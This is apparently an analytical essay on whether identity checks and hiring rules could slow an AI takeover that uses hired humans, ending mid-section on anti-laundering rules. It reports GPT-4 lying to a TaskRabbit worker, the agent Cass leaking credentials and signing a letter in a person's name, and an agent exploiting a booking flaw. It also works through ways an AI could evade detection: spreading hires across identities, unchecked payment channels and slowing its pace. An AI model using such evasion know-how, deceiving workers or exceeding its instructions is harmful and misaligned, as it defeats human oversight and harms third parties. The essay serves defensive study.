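# Identity Checks and Hiring Rules as a Brake on AI Takeover with Human Help

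## How an AI system can hire a person, and where it can be stopped

In a human-assisted takeover, a misaligned AI system seizes power with help from people who, knowingly or not, do work that the AI cannot do itself. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Software on a server can write, plan, trade and send messages, but it cannot carry a parcel or look inside a building. People do both for pay, often for customers they never meet, and an AI with money could be one of those customers.

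Anyone who hires a stranger online goes through several businesses that could check who is hiring, including the platform that lists the job and the bank or card company that moves the money. In most countries, know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who a customer is before serving them and to monitor the account afterwards. Governments wrote these rules to combat money laundering. Applied to AI, they would create friction, meaning anything that adds cost, delay, traceability or risk of detection to a hire without forbidding it. They would also create friction for AI agents (systems that take actions for a user with little supervision) that hire people for lawful purposes.

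### The argument from hired labour

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AIs of roughly human ability want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. If training such a system takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computing power used for training would cover 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough to run several hundred million copies for a year. But the AIs would lack a safe place to run, because people could switch off the servers.

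In Karnofsky's account, the AIs win human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names, so everything officially belongs to a person and the authorities have little to notice. In footnotes, Karnofsky adds that an AI might do some of this alone, by impersonating a customer to rent server time, or by signing a contract digitally and sending the money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. Karnofsky does not say whose bank account it would be, and the case for identity checks depends largely on that question.

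The following year, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR, tried to measure how close AI systems were to supporting themselves. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues counted a system as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" if it could make money, turn money into computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan failed. They listed paying people to commit crimes among the crude harms that could become serious if large numbers of copies attempted them. The four agents they built on the language models GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest of 12 tasks. One agent, told to phish a consenting student's password, never got its fake login page online because it gave up on one hosting company after meeting a security check and repeatedly clicked the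 wrong element on the next company's site.

Those were 2023 models, and Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control, but noted that they were getting better at operating autonomously. In November, Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) described Cass, an agent to which the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave email, social media and a payment card. Cass designed a mug and opened an online shop without anyone showing it how, but sold no mugs. When sent to buy 50 paperclips, it found a cheap offer but could not pass the seller's anti-bot tests, and the attempt cost over $100 in fees for running the AI.

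Two papers from early 2026 examine how AI agents could hire people through online marketplaces. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that earlier researchers expected AI to need advanced robotics before it could do anything physical, and argues that hiring platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork have removed that need. A hired worker can handle objects, drive, and report what they sense. For example, an agent could ask someone to smell whether food has gone off. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, begin with an assumption in computer security that attackers who need accomplices must find them slowly, on dark-web forums or through personal contacts. If software can order labour through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), much of that delay disappears. Neither paper documents an AI hiring people to gain power,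 and hiring people for errands is much less than setting up the rented headquarters Karnofsky describes.

### One commission from listing to payment

Krook quotes a listing that an AI agent posted on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people. The task was to meet the agent's user, David, at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at 19:30 on 13 February 2026 with a cold Pepsi. A commission is a paid task like this one, from the listing to the payment, and the requester is whoever posts it and pays for it. David is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts and who has to answer for it.

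Hiring a person this way takes seven steps. Platforms differ widely in what they require in practice, so the checks below are ones that someone could apply, not necessarily ones in use.

1. The agent gets an account. The platform can demand an identity document or a company registration, or settle for an email address. It may also run an anti-bot test, which looks for a human at the keyboard and reveals nothing about whose money is involved. David can skip all this by handing the agent his own login.
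2. It funds the account. David's bank established who he was when he opened his account there, and the platform can compare the name on the card with the name on the profile. With cryptocurrency, the exchange that sold the coins may be the only business that ever asked.
3. It posts the task. The platform can screen the text for forbidden work and require the requester to declare on whose behalf it is hiring.
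4. It chooses a worker. Applicants can look at the requester's profile and stay away if it is empty. On RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar found identity badges on workers' profiles, but nothing that reliably told a worker whether the requester was a person or a program.
5. It gives instructions. The worker can now ask directly who wants this done and why. So can a shopkeeper or a doorman, if the errand is stranger than a soft drink.
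6. It receives proof, perhaps a photograph of the handover. The platform can keep the picture and the messages for an investigator, and David can say whether he ordered anything.
7. It pays. If the platform holds the money in escrow (with a third party until the work is done), that third party can delay the release and ask where the money came from. A payment company can also notice one account paying a great many strangers.

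The parties best placed to verify an identity are those that open accounts at the start of the process and those that move money at the end. Between those steps, stopping the plan depends on somebody noticing that a task is odd, and a competent planner can make each task ordinary. Krook imagines a bank robbery in which an AI agent hires people separately to rent a van, drive it somewhere and teach lock-picking. A worker who does not know the purpose, whom criminal law calls an innocent agent, has nothing to report.

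Anonymous commissioning is buying human work in such a way that no worker, platform or investigator can find an accountable principal. Even if the worker doesn't know who the buyer is, the commission is still accountable if the platform or the bank knows and would tell an investigator.

No common standard passes the principal's name along through all seven steps. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed work on AI agents up to the end of August 2026. Among the systems they examined, they found no general protocol that agents could use to recruit, pay and verify human workers across institutions. They picked representative examples and did not search exhaustively, so an obscure protocol might exist.

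Two widely used standards come close to covering how an AI agent hires a person, but they only provide ways to go back to whoever set the work. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to outside tools, lets a tool's server ask the user a question during a task. Agent2Agent, which agents use to pass work to each other, can pause a task until more input arrives. RentAHuman lets an agent search for people, post a task, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence and release the money, but Zhu and Cai treat this as one marketplace's interface rather than a shared standard. For now, each business in the chain decides for itself what to ask, and may not pass on what it learns to the next.

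### The TaskRabbit test of 2023

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person followed this sequence, except that people did the first two steps. OpenAI's 2023 safety document for GPT-4 included an excerpt from a test in which the model dealt with a worker on TaskRabbit, a platform for odd jobs. After the excerpt drew more attention than the testers at the Alignment Research Center expected, they published a fuller record, *The TaskRabbit example*.

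The testers told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They instructed it to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves them. They also gave it a working TaskRabbit login, an invented name (Mary Brown), a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its written commands, clicking buttons and typing back what the pages showed. The researcher was fairly forgiving when a command was ambiguous.

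Within that arrangement, the model wrote the listing, offered $20, picked a worker and sent the details. About 15 minutes into the chat, the worker reported that the account was ready. Logging in brought up another CAPTCHA. The model proposed delegating it to another copy of itself, but the researcher deleted that reasoning and wrote in its place that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot.

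When another puzzle appeared, the worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, then said it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle and got five stars and a 10% tip. By then the CAPTCHA had timed out, plausibly because going through a human was slow, and the researcher ended the test.

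This is weak evidence that an AI of 2023 could hire someone unaided. The testers supplied the account and the payment card, which are the two things an identity check guards, as well as the idea of hiring. The record is more informative about the worker, who was the only person on the other side of the transaction to ask what the requester was, had no way to check the answer, and carried on. TaskRabbit's own messages called the requester "Mary". The hiring was still not anonymous, because a real organisation was behind the card and an investigator with the payment records could presumably have found it.

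### Three kinds of requester

A new listing on a platform may come from an agent doing what a known user asked, an agent that has gone beyond what its user asked, or an AI under no one's control. The text of the listing could be the same in all three cases.

If David asked for his Pepsi, the agent is following a known user's instructions. Zhu and Cai describe the principal as the source of both the objective and the legitimate authority to pursue it, and this agent has both. It can answer "Who are you?" truthfully, so a check takes some of David's time and privacy and leaves a record. But many checks are designed for a person at the keyboard, and an honest agent can fail where its user would pass, as Cass did with the paperclips. One proposed remedy is agent credentials, which are digital records that tie an agent to its principal.

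Identity checks do little to stop agents that exceed their instructions, because these agents also have a real user. Fry's team told the agent Cass to report a pothole in Greenwich. According to the publication Human Resources Director, Cass filed the complaint, then also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. In August 2026, TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) described an agent in Australia that found the class full and exploited a flaw in the booking system to jump the queue. It reportedly knocked another person off the waiting list (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*).

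Neither of those agents hired anyone. Krook imagines one that does. Its user types "make me lots of money", and it hires people on Fiverr to set up a company and organise meetings. The user later returns to find a pyramid scheme. Mehta and Deshkumar saw hints of agents hiring on their own initiative on RentAHuman, including an account named after a coding assistant that was posting subtasks, but they could not rule out that a person was directing the activity.

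In Krook's story, the bank verified the user long ago and the card is genuine, so KYC raises no alarm. A spending cap, a message asking the user to confirm the job, or a platform's refusal to list it has a better chance of stopping the hire. But Zhu and Cai warn that people who see too many approval prompts get used to them and approve without checking, so it probably makes sense to save the prompts for unusual jobs. Identity records still matter afterwards because they lead to somebody who can shut the agent down. It is much less clear whether that person is liable. Krook argues that if the user intended no crime, the developer did not foresee one and the workers knew of none, existing criminal law may hold nobody responsible.

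An AI with no accountable principal might be a copy running on stolen model weights, or an agent on machines that nobody supervises. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes Moltbunker, a project that promised to let agents deploy and copy themselves across a decentralised network. The post says Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that something similar could plausibly work within a year. An AI with no accountable principal can't truthfully pass a bank's identity checks, so it has to invent a person, use a real person's account, or buy labour from someone who doesn't check identity.

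An account may not be hard to get. Fry, posing in a group chat as an engineer called George, told Cass that its memory was about to be lost and could be restored only if it disclosed everything. The team had warned Cass not to share anything sensitive with George, but Cass handed over its API keys, usernames and passwords, then posted them on a public website.

A willing human ally is harder to guard against. Someone who knowingly rents a server for an AI under their own name and passport passes every identity check, and the commissions that follow look just like David's. KYC can establish who the customer is but can't establish whose plan the customer is serving. But finding such a person takes the AI longer than posting a listing, and the person can change their mind and go to the police.

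## How friction could slow a takeover: cost, delay, detection and scale

Checks on who is hiring could hamper an AI's plan in four ways. They can raise the price of each commission, delay it, and leave records that connect it to other commissions. Each commission also carries some chance that somebody notices what is going on. An AI with enough money and patience can absorb the higher prices and delays. Records and the risk of detection are harder to overcome because they build up as the plan grows, and they provide most of the case for friction.

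### Price and waiting time

Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker on RentAHuman, so 200 errands would cost about $5,000. If checks tripled the price, the errands would cost about $15,000. That could stop an agent like Cass, which tried to sell mugs and sold none. It would make little difference to the AIs in Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay, which make money through quantitative trading and might together run an economy as large as the human one.

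Hiring can be slow even without extra checks. In February 2026, Futurism's *Meat Space* described a RentAHuman listing that offered $40 to collect a package from a San Francisco post office. Thirty people applied, but two days later the package was still there.

An added delay slows a plan most when its tasks must be done one after another. Suppose a check adds two days to every commission. An AI that runs 200 commissions in sequence loses 400 days. It loses 20 days if it can run them in ten batches of 20, and two days if it can run them all at once. A wait at account opening slows the plan even less, since the AI can open its accounts long before it needs them.

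Friction might not hinder some AIs. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky suggests that a hostile AI's best strategy may be to stay helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more, and to act only when it is too late to stop it. The host, Rob Wiblin, objects that a newer model with different goals may replace it in the meantime. Karnofsky agrees that this could set the AI a deadline, and wants people to add to the time pressure by making progress on alignment. Losing twenty days matters much more to an AI with a few months left than to one with decades. A deadline also prevents the AI from making its commissions harder to connect by spreading them out over time.

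### The chance of at least one detection

Suppose each commission has the same chance p of detection, meaning that somebody works out that no accountable principal stands behind the job and does something about it. Suppose also that the commissions are independent, so the fate of one has no bearing on the next. A single commission then escapes with probability 1 − p. Two both escape with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N of them all escape with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In every other case there is at least one detection, so the chance of that is

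1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Nobody has measured p, the chance that any one commission is detected, for an AI that hires people, so the numbers here are illustrative. If a plan needs 200 commissions and p is 1%, the chance that all of them escape detection is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one detection is about 87%. If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one detection is only about 18%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th commission in the first case and at the 693rd in the second.

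When the total risk is small, it is roughly the number of commissions, N, times the risk of each, p. A plan with 20 commissions at 1% each has about the same total risk, 18%, as one with 200 at 0.1% each. An AI can lower its risk by finding a plan that needs fewer people or by hiring them where nobody checks.

An AI could avoid checks by moving its hiring to unchecked channels, which is a form of displacement. Suppose it moves 150 of its 200 commissions to channels where p, the chance of detecting each one, is 0.1%, while the other 50 have to stay at 1%, perhaps because they involve a bank or a licensed trade. The chance that all 200 go undetected is 0.999¹⁵⁰ × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 52%. The chance of at least one detection therefore falls from 87% to about 48%.

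Most of the remaining risk of detection comes from the 50 commissions that stayed in checked channels. On their own, they would give a 39% chance of detection, compared with 14% for the 150 that moved. If all 200 could move, the overall chance would drop to 18%. How much protection remains after displacement therefore depends largely on whether a takeover includes steps that no unchecked channel can supply.

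### Identities and linked records

Mehta and Deshkumar found one RentAHuman account that posted 20 listings under three display names ("User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor"), with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. They could link all 20 listings because the platform's server had given the account an ID that stayed the same when the display name changed.

Suppose 20 commissions is also about as many as one account can support before it attracts attention. A plan with 200 commissions then needs ten accounts, and ten identities if the platform allows each verified person only one account. An AI with money can commission hundreds of errands, but it has to invent, steal or borrow every identity, and each attempt carries its own risk of exposing the plan. If that risk is 5% per identity, acquiring ten has about a 40% chance of exposing the plan before anyone runs an errand.

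The AI could use fewer identities, but then anyone who catches one commission can look up the others on the same account. The table shows how many of 200 commissions investigators would uncover on average if p is 1% and catching one commission reveals all the others on its account but none on any other account.

| Identities | Commissions on each | Average number uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 173 |
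| 10 | 20 | 36 |
| 40 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 | 2 |

The chance of at least one detection is 87% in every row, but a detection reveals much more in some rows than in others. An investigator who finds 36 odd errands may be able to see what they are for, while two would reveal little. An AI that wants to keep its plan hidden therefore has to collect more identities, which identity checks make scarce. Any link between the accounts, such as a shared payment card, makes the extra identities less effective at hiding the plan.

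*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a model of covert groups in which catching one member can expose that member's direct contacts. When contacts are easy to trace, the layout that best combines secrecy with communication is a star, in which each member deals only with the centre. An AI that hires strangers gets this layout by default, since the workers need not know of one another. If investigators catch one of 200 workers and trace the contact, they expose the centre, but the other 199 workers stay hidden.

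But the model covers only direct contacts. An investigator with account and payment records can trace a worker to the account that paid them, and from there to every other worker it paid. The star layout is therefore risky for an AI whose accounts are easy to trace.

Somebody has to hold those records and look at them together. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) notes that detecting a network depends on observing the relationships within it, and that covert groups may be most vulnerable during short bursts of contact. Distant members of the 9/11 plot, for example, met to coordinate and then let their ties go dormant. An AI's hired workers might be similarly exposed when one hands a parcel to another, or when a single account sends money to several others.

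The relevant records are scattered. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, drew on 14 expert interviews and other research to list 12 traces that an AI outside human control might leave. They treat financial records, including billing anomalies and unusual purchases of computing power, as a useful complement to monitoring network traffic. They found no institution that combines these kinds of evidence to look for such an AI. They also gave a low rating to continuous activity at an inhuman pace, because it is easy to mimic. An AI that knew investigators were looking for 28-second gaps could also slow down to avoid detection.

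### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption behind the 87% is probably that detections are independent. One AI writes all the listings, and a handful of platforms screen them, so if the first few get through, the rest probably will too. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be careful, with p at 0.1% for every commission, or careless, with p at 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one detection drops to 58%. In the extreme case, where the same check catches either every commission or none, 200 commissions are no more likely to lead to a detection than one.

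*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one path to catastrophe, but that claims about overall risk must account for alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities. For example, if ten platforms rely on the same identity-checking company, a forged document that fools the company once could give access to all ten.

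The single number p also covers several steps. A check has to raise an alert, and somebody has to understand it and have the time and means to act. If 1% of commissions raise an alert but people understand and act on only one alert in ten, then p is 0.1% and the overall risk is back at 18%. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. False alarms about lawful jobs would take up some of the same limited attention.

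Even a careful investigator may mistake an AI's account for an ordinary fraudster's, since fraudsters usually are behind accounts with false names and the AI's might look no different. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky worries about a serious AI incident that nobody recognises as one. Many customers use AI models under agreements that require every interaction to be deleted, so if an AI did harm with a person's credentials, the person would appear to be responsible. Karnofsky suggests looking for a compromise, such as keeping the records for a limited period in a secure environment. If investigators shut down the account as ordinary fraud, the AI would still lose that identity, but nobody would learn that an AI was involved.

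Many tasks may raise no suspicion. Krook compares the AI to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells the rest of the team only what they need to know. Mehta and Deshkumar note that a sophisticated poster could also reword forbidden requests and split up large orders to get past screening. If only ten of the 200 commissions look odd to anyone, and each of those has a 1% chance of detection, the overall risk of detection is below 10%. Identity checks have an advantage over checks on the task itself, because an ordinary job such as picking up a parcel becomes suspicious if the customer who ordered it turns out not to exist.

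### Grimes's model of leaking conspiracies

There is some evidence about how often people give away secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to estimate how long a large conspiracy could survive. In the model, each conspirator has a small chance p of exposing the secret in a given year, whether by blowing the whistle or by accident, and a single leak is enough to end it. For N conspirators, the expected number of leaks per year is

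φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This is the detection formula with people in place of commissions. If the number of conspirators stays constant, the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−φt).

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He used high estimates of how many people were involved, which favours the conspirators by lowering p. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although far fewer probably knew about the programme. The lowest estimate of p was about four in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave a figure 60 times higher. At the lowest rate, a conspiracy of up to about 2,500 people can keep its risk of exposure below 5% over five years. Over ten years, the limit is half that.

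Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) acknowledged that the original formula works only for a constant number of conspirators. If the number changes, φ has to be added up over time. The original paper's conclusions still held, but the correction matters for an AI that recruits as it goes. Grimes reused the corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which treats leaks as independent and memoryless, so a conspirator who has kept quiet for nine years is as likely to talk in the tenth as in the first.

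In this formula, φ can never exceed one leak a year, so even a conspiracy of billions would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The formula is therefore a poor guide to a plan that involves a great many people for a few weeks.

For 200 conspirators over one year, Grimes's rates give a risk of exposure between 0.08% and about 5%, far below the 87% in the worked example. But the model covers only leaks by insiders, not discovery by outsiders such as a bank or platform that checks a customer's identity.

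Grimes's model fits unwitting workers badly. It counts only people who know enough about the deception to reveal it, so if an AI hires 200 strangers who know nothing, the predicted risk is zero. Yet those strangers, unlike Grimes's conspirators, have no reason to keep quiet. Someone paid $40 for an odd delivery may talk about it at dinner that evening. That would reveal very little, though, whereas the model assumes that any leak ends the whole conspiracy. A conspirator also remains a risk for as long as the secret matters, while a worker may spend half an hour on an errand and forget about it, leaving the account records as the main evidence.

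The model better fits people who knowingly rent servers or buy property for an AI, because they share a secret that any of them could expose. Grimes thinks that successful conspiracies probably stay secret mainly because few people are involved. An AI with three such allies would be much safer from exposure than one with 300.

### The dispute over very capable AI

Sceptics argue that an AI able to take over the world can also get past identity checks and hiring rules. The Cold Takes essay recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of a superintelligent AI that plans better than any human and never attempts a takeover that people might detect and stop. The formula is irrelevant to such an AI, which would act only once p was close to zero. Karnofsky's own argument relies on large numbers of AIs and on human allies, and does not need superintelligence.

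Existing test results give the sceptics some support. RepliBench uses 86 tasks to measure whether an AI agent can copy itself and keep itself running, and the skills it tests include passing identity verification. TakeoverBench's *Self-proliferation* page lists scores rising from 13% for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. These scores cover the whole benchmark, so they don't measure how often a model got past an identity check. The site had also gone 13 months without an update, and today's models are far more capable.

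People who think friction is worthwhile reply that the first AI to attempt a takeover may be much weaker than the one Bostrom describes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky argues that making takeover very hard while AI is still "human-level-ish" could help people get useful work out of it and prepare for what comes next. He also expects that some AIs will not be consistently rational and may cause trouble even when doing so is foolish. Checks have the best chance of catching those AIs. Wiblin adds that an AI has reason to avoid unnecessary suspicious acts, since each one is another chance to get caught.

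An AI that calculates an 87% risk of detection may decide not to hire anybody. The delay is valuable if people use it to improve alignment or to replace the model with a safer one. But the risk of detection also pushes the AI towards doing nothing until it is too powerful to stop, and identity checks can't stop an AI that isn't hiring.

Friction might also give people a warning. A single confirmed case of an AI hiring people under false names, with no person or organization behind it, would be hard to dismiss as speculation. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could count on them to stop a takeover. People in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. If an AI takeover attempt began as suddenly, the warning might come only a week ahead, which would be much less useful than two years' notice.

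The sceptics are right that friction hardly matters only if an AI does not need hired help until it can get as many clean identities as it wants without leaving a trail, and can wait until then despite the risk of being replaced. The defenders are right only if some AI makes an attempt before that point, with a plan that needs many commissions or must be finished quickly. Some of those commissions must also be impossible to move to unchecked channels, and somebody must understand what an alert means in time to act. The defenders' case needs more assumptions, but they claim only that friction would stop or expose some attempts by weaker systems.

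Neither side expects paperwork to hold back a vastly superior AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky concedes that beyond some point a hostile AI would leave people in serious trouble. They disagree mainly about how long the period before that point will last and whether any AI will attempt a takeover during it. If AI passes through that period in a few months, only checks already working when it begins can make much difference.

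## Know-your-customer checks on accounts and payments

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the largest set of identity checks already in operation. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, writes the international standards, and about 180 countries have accepted them. The system targets criminals who need to hide where their money came from. An AI with no accountable principal has a different problem, because it may have money but has nobody to open the account.

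### What the bank does

Suppose David sets up a small company and wants a bank account for it so that his agent can pay people for errands. In most rich countries, the bank would take six steps.

1. It collects identity data. Before opening an account for a person, a US bank needs a name, date of birth, address and identification number. For a company it also needs the company's own details, such as a tax number.
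2. It verifies the data against a passport or driving licence, or against records such as a credit bureau's. An online bank may ask for a selfie and compare it with the photograph on the document.
3. It finds the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. US banks ask about anyone who owns 25% or more. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below that line, so banks also ask for one person who runs the business.
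4. It screens the names against sanctions lists.
5. It monitors the account, usually with software that flags payments out of keeping with what the customer said the account was for.
6. It reports suspicions to the national financial intelligence unit, a public agency that collects such reports. US banks may not tell the customer that they have filed one.

*What Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023) describes know-your-customer rules as making banks the gatekeepers of the financial system, with fines for those that fail. The state writes the rules, and a private company applies them when it decides whether a customer's passport looks genuine.

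An AI without a principal can easily enter a name on a form, but it has more trouble when the bank requires an identity document and a matching face, or asks which person owns the company. Sanctions screening does little here, because an invented person isn't on any sanctions list.

Monitoring is also a weak obstacle, because the software mostly looks for signs of crime. The AIs in Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay earn their money by trading, so it might come from a legal source, and their payments to people might look ordinary because many small businesses pay freelancers. However, US banks must keep a customer's identity data for five years after the account closes, so an investigator who finds one odd errand can later ask the bank who paid for it.

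### Where a payment to a worker meets the check

How much an AI has to reveal depends on how it pays.

| Method of payment | Who has to identify the requester | What can go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The requester's bank | Whether the account holder is the one using the account |
| Card | The company that issued the card | The platform may see only a working card number |
| Balance on a hiring platform | The platform or its payment processor, if the law treats it as a payment business | The processor may identify the workers it pays and know little about the requester |
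| Account at a crypto exchange | The exchange | Exchanges in some countries face little supervision |
| Stablecoin | The issuer, when someone buys coins from it or cashes them in | People who get their coins from someone else never deal with the issuer |
| Self-held crypto wallet | Nobody | The requester's identity |

A stablecoin is a crypto token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. A self-held wallet is software that stores the secret key controlling some coins. Anyone who can run a program can make one without a company's approval. If an AI pays a worker in stablecoins from such a wallet, the worker may later sell the coins through an exchange. The exchange will then identify the worker, but it has no way of knowing who paid the worker.

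Self-held wallets have some drawbacks for an AI that wants to stay hidden. If the AI buys coins with ordinary money, it will probably face an exchange's identity check, though it would avoid this by earning crypto for online work. Most blockchains keep a permanent public record of transfers, so an investigator can link payments from one wallet even without knowing who owns it. Issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze coins in a wallet they don't control. Some workers won't accept crypto.

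Since 2019, FATF's international rules have asked countries to apply KYC to exchanges and other businesses that hold or move crypto for customers. The "travel rule" requires those businesses to pass the names of the sender and recipient along with a transfer. Countries may set a threshold of $1,000 or €1,000, below which the businesses need not verify the names unless something looks suspicious. A transfer between two self-held wallets involves no such business, so nobody is required to identify the sender or recipient.

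In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act covers banks and crypto exchanges, and the travel rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, brings issuers of payment stablecoins under the Bank Secrecy Act and requires them to be able to freeze coins under a lawful order. The GENIUS Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

The EU is stricter about crypto. Since the end of 2024, crypto companies have had to include the sender's and recipient's names with every transfer between them, however small. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-held wallet, the company must also check whether the wallet belongs to the customer. From July 2027, EU law will ban crypto companies from offering anonymous accounts. World Finance's *Europe's dirty money problem* describes the EU's new anti-laundering authority, which began work in July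 2025, as a bold step, but notes that Europe has struggled to control the problem despite its tougher rules.

These thresholds make sense for catching launderers, who have to move large sums, but errands are cheap. A payment at RentAHuman's median price of $25 is far below both the American and international thresholds for the travel rule. All 200 commissions in the earlier example would cost $5,000, the amount at which a US bank must report activity it finds suspicious. Spread over ten accounts, that is $500 each. A bank is allowed to report smaller sums, but it would first have to find something suspicious about them.

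The travel rule also passes names only between payment companies, so the worker and the hiring platform learn nothing from it. It makes an investigator's job easier, but only after somebody has decided to investigate.

### Researchers posing as customers

The best evidence on how well firms follow KYC rules comes from researchers who pretended to be customers. In 2010 and 2011, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily someone could buy an untraceable shell company. A shell company does no real business, but it can own assets and hold a bank account. The team invented 21 international consultants and used their names to email firms that set up companies for clients (Sharman 2014, *Global Shell Games*). Each email asked what identity documents the firm needed, if any.

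Some of the consultants looked harmless. Others had profiles that suggested corruption or terrorist financing, and some offered to pay extra if the firm skipped the paperwork. The researchers assigned the profiles to firms at random, so differences in replies between profiles would show how firms responded to risk.

The preliminary conference paper *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives the results. Of 7,146 emails, 4,365 got no answer and 747 got a refusal. In 1,418 cases the firm asked for photo identification, though about half of those firms did not ask for a certified copy. In the remaining 616 cases, the firm was willing to set up an untraceable company for a fictitious customer without any identification. That is about 9% of the emails and 22% of the replies.

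The paper converts these rates into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer has to approach before one offers a company without asking for identification. Worldwide it was 11. It was more than 25 in offshore financial centres, 12 in developing countries and only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, which had pushed for the rules. American firms seldom answered, but more than 40% of those that did offered a company without asking for identification. FATF had put heavy pressure on the offshore centres to reform, which probably explains why they did better.

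Having to send ten or so emails to get an offer of a company is very little protection against software that can write emails. If each email has a 10% chance of success and the replies are independent, there is a 96% chance that 30 emails will bring at least one offer. However, some of the firms might have asked for a passport before handing over a company, and the new owner would still have had to pass a bank's checks to open an account for it.

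Sharman reports that firms replied to high-risk and low-risk customers in much the same way, although they were warier of possible terrorist financing. American firms also took more care when an email wrongly stated that the US tax authority enforced the ownership rules.

In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) analysed 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. To test whether reminders helped, some requests quoted the international rules, warned of penalties or appealed to proper conduct. The reminders made little difference across the whole sample, though firms in tax havens did respond to them. Countries' official grades also predicted little of what firms did, and even the grade for the FATF standard on beneficial ownership explained less than 4% of the variation.

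Findley and Gullo's paper found a somewhat closer link using a different measure, an index of laws on financial secrecy and money laundering in 61 jurisdictions. Firms in places with stricter laws complied more, but the index explained only 17% of the variation in compliance. The US stood out because its rules were much better on paper than in practice.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches, and found no visible improvement after ten years of new rules. The share of approaches that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share met with full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals also became more common. Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into the change, since the list of firms was different and came from web searches both times.

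One of those new rules was the public register of beneficial owners. Such registers often recorded what owners reported without checking it. The British one, for example, included a false entry for a Jesus Christ living in Heaven. In November 2025 the UK began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identity. In March 2025, by contrast, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the US from reporting their owners to a new federal register.

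Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, set up real shell companies and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked innocuous. This made little or no difference to how often banks offered their services or properly identified the owners, even though banks have more to lose than company-formation firms and, under the rules, should look harder at riskier customers. The amount of money the customer offered to bring made just as little difference.

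A bank that demanded a certified passport from everyone would also treat risky and safe customers alike, so that result doesn't prove that banks are lax. Findley and colleagues think the most likely explanation may be that staff follow the same script whoever is asking. For an AI, supplying the documents the script requires matters more than presenting a respectable business plan, which won't help without them. If it has the documents, an odd plan may not hurt its chances.

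### Pol's estimate and the objections to it

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that anti-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, which is the most quoted verdict on the rules and one of the harshest. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying sums: authorities intercept about $3 billion of the some $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or roughly $100 for every $1 intercepted.

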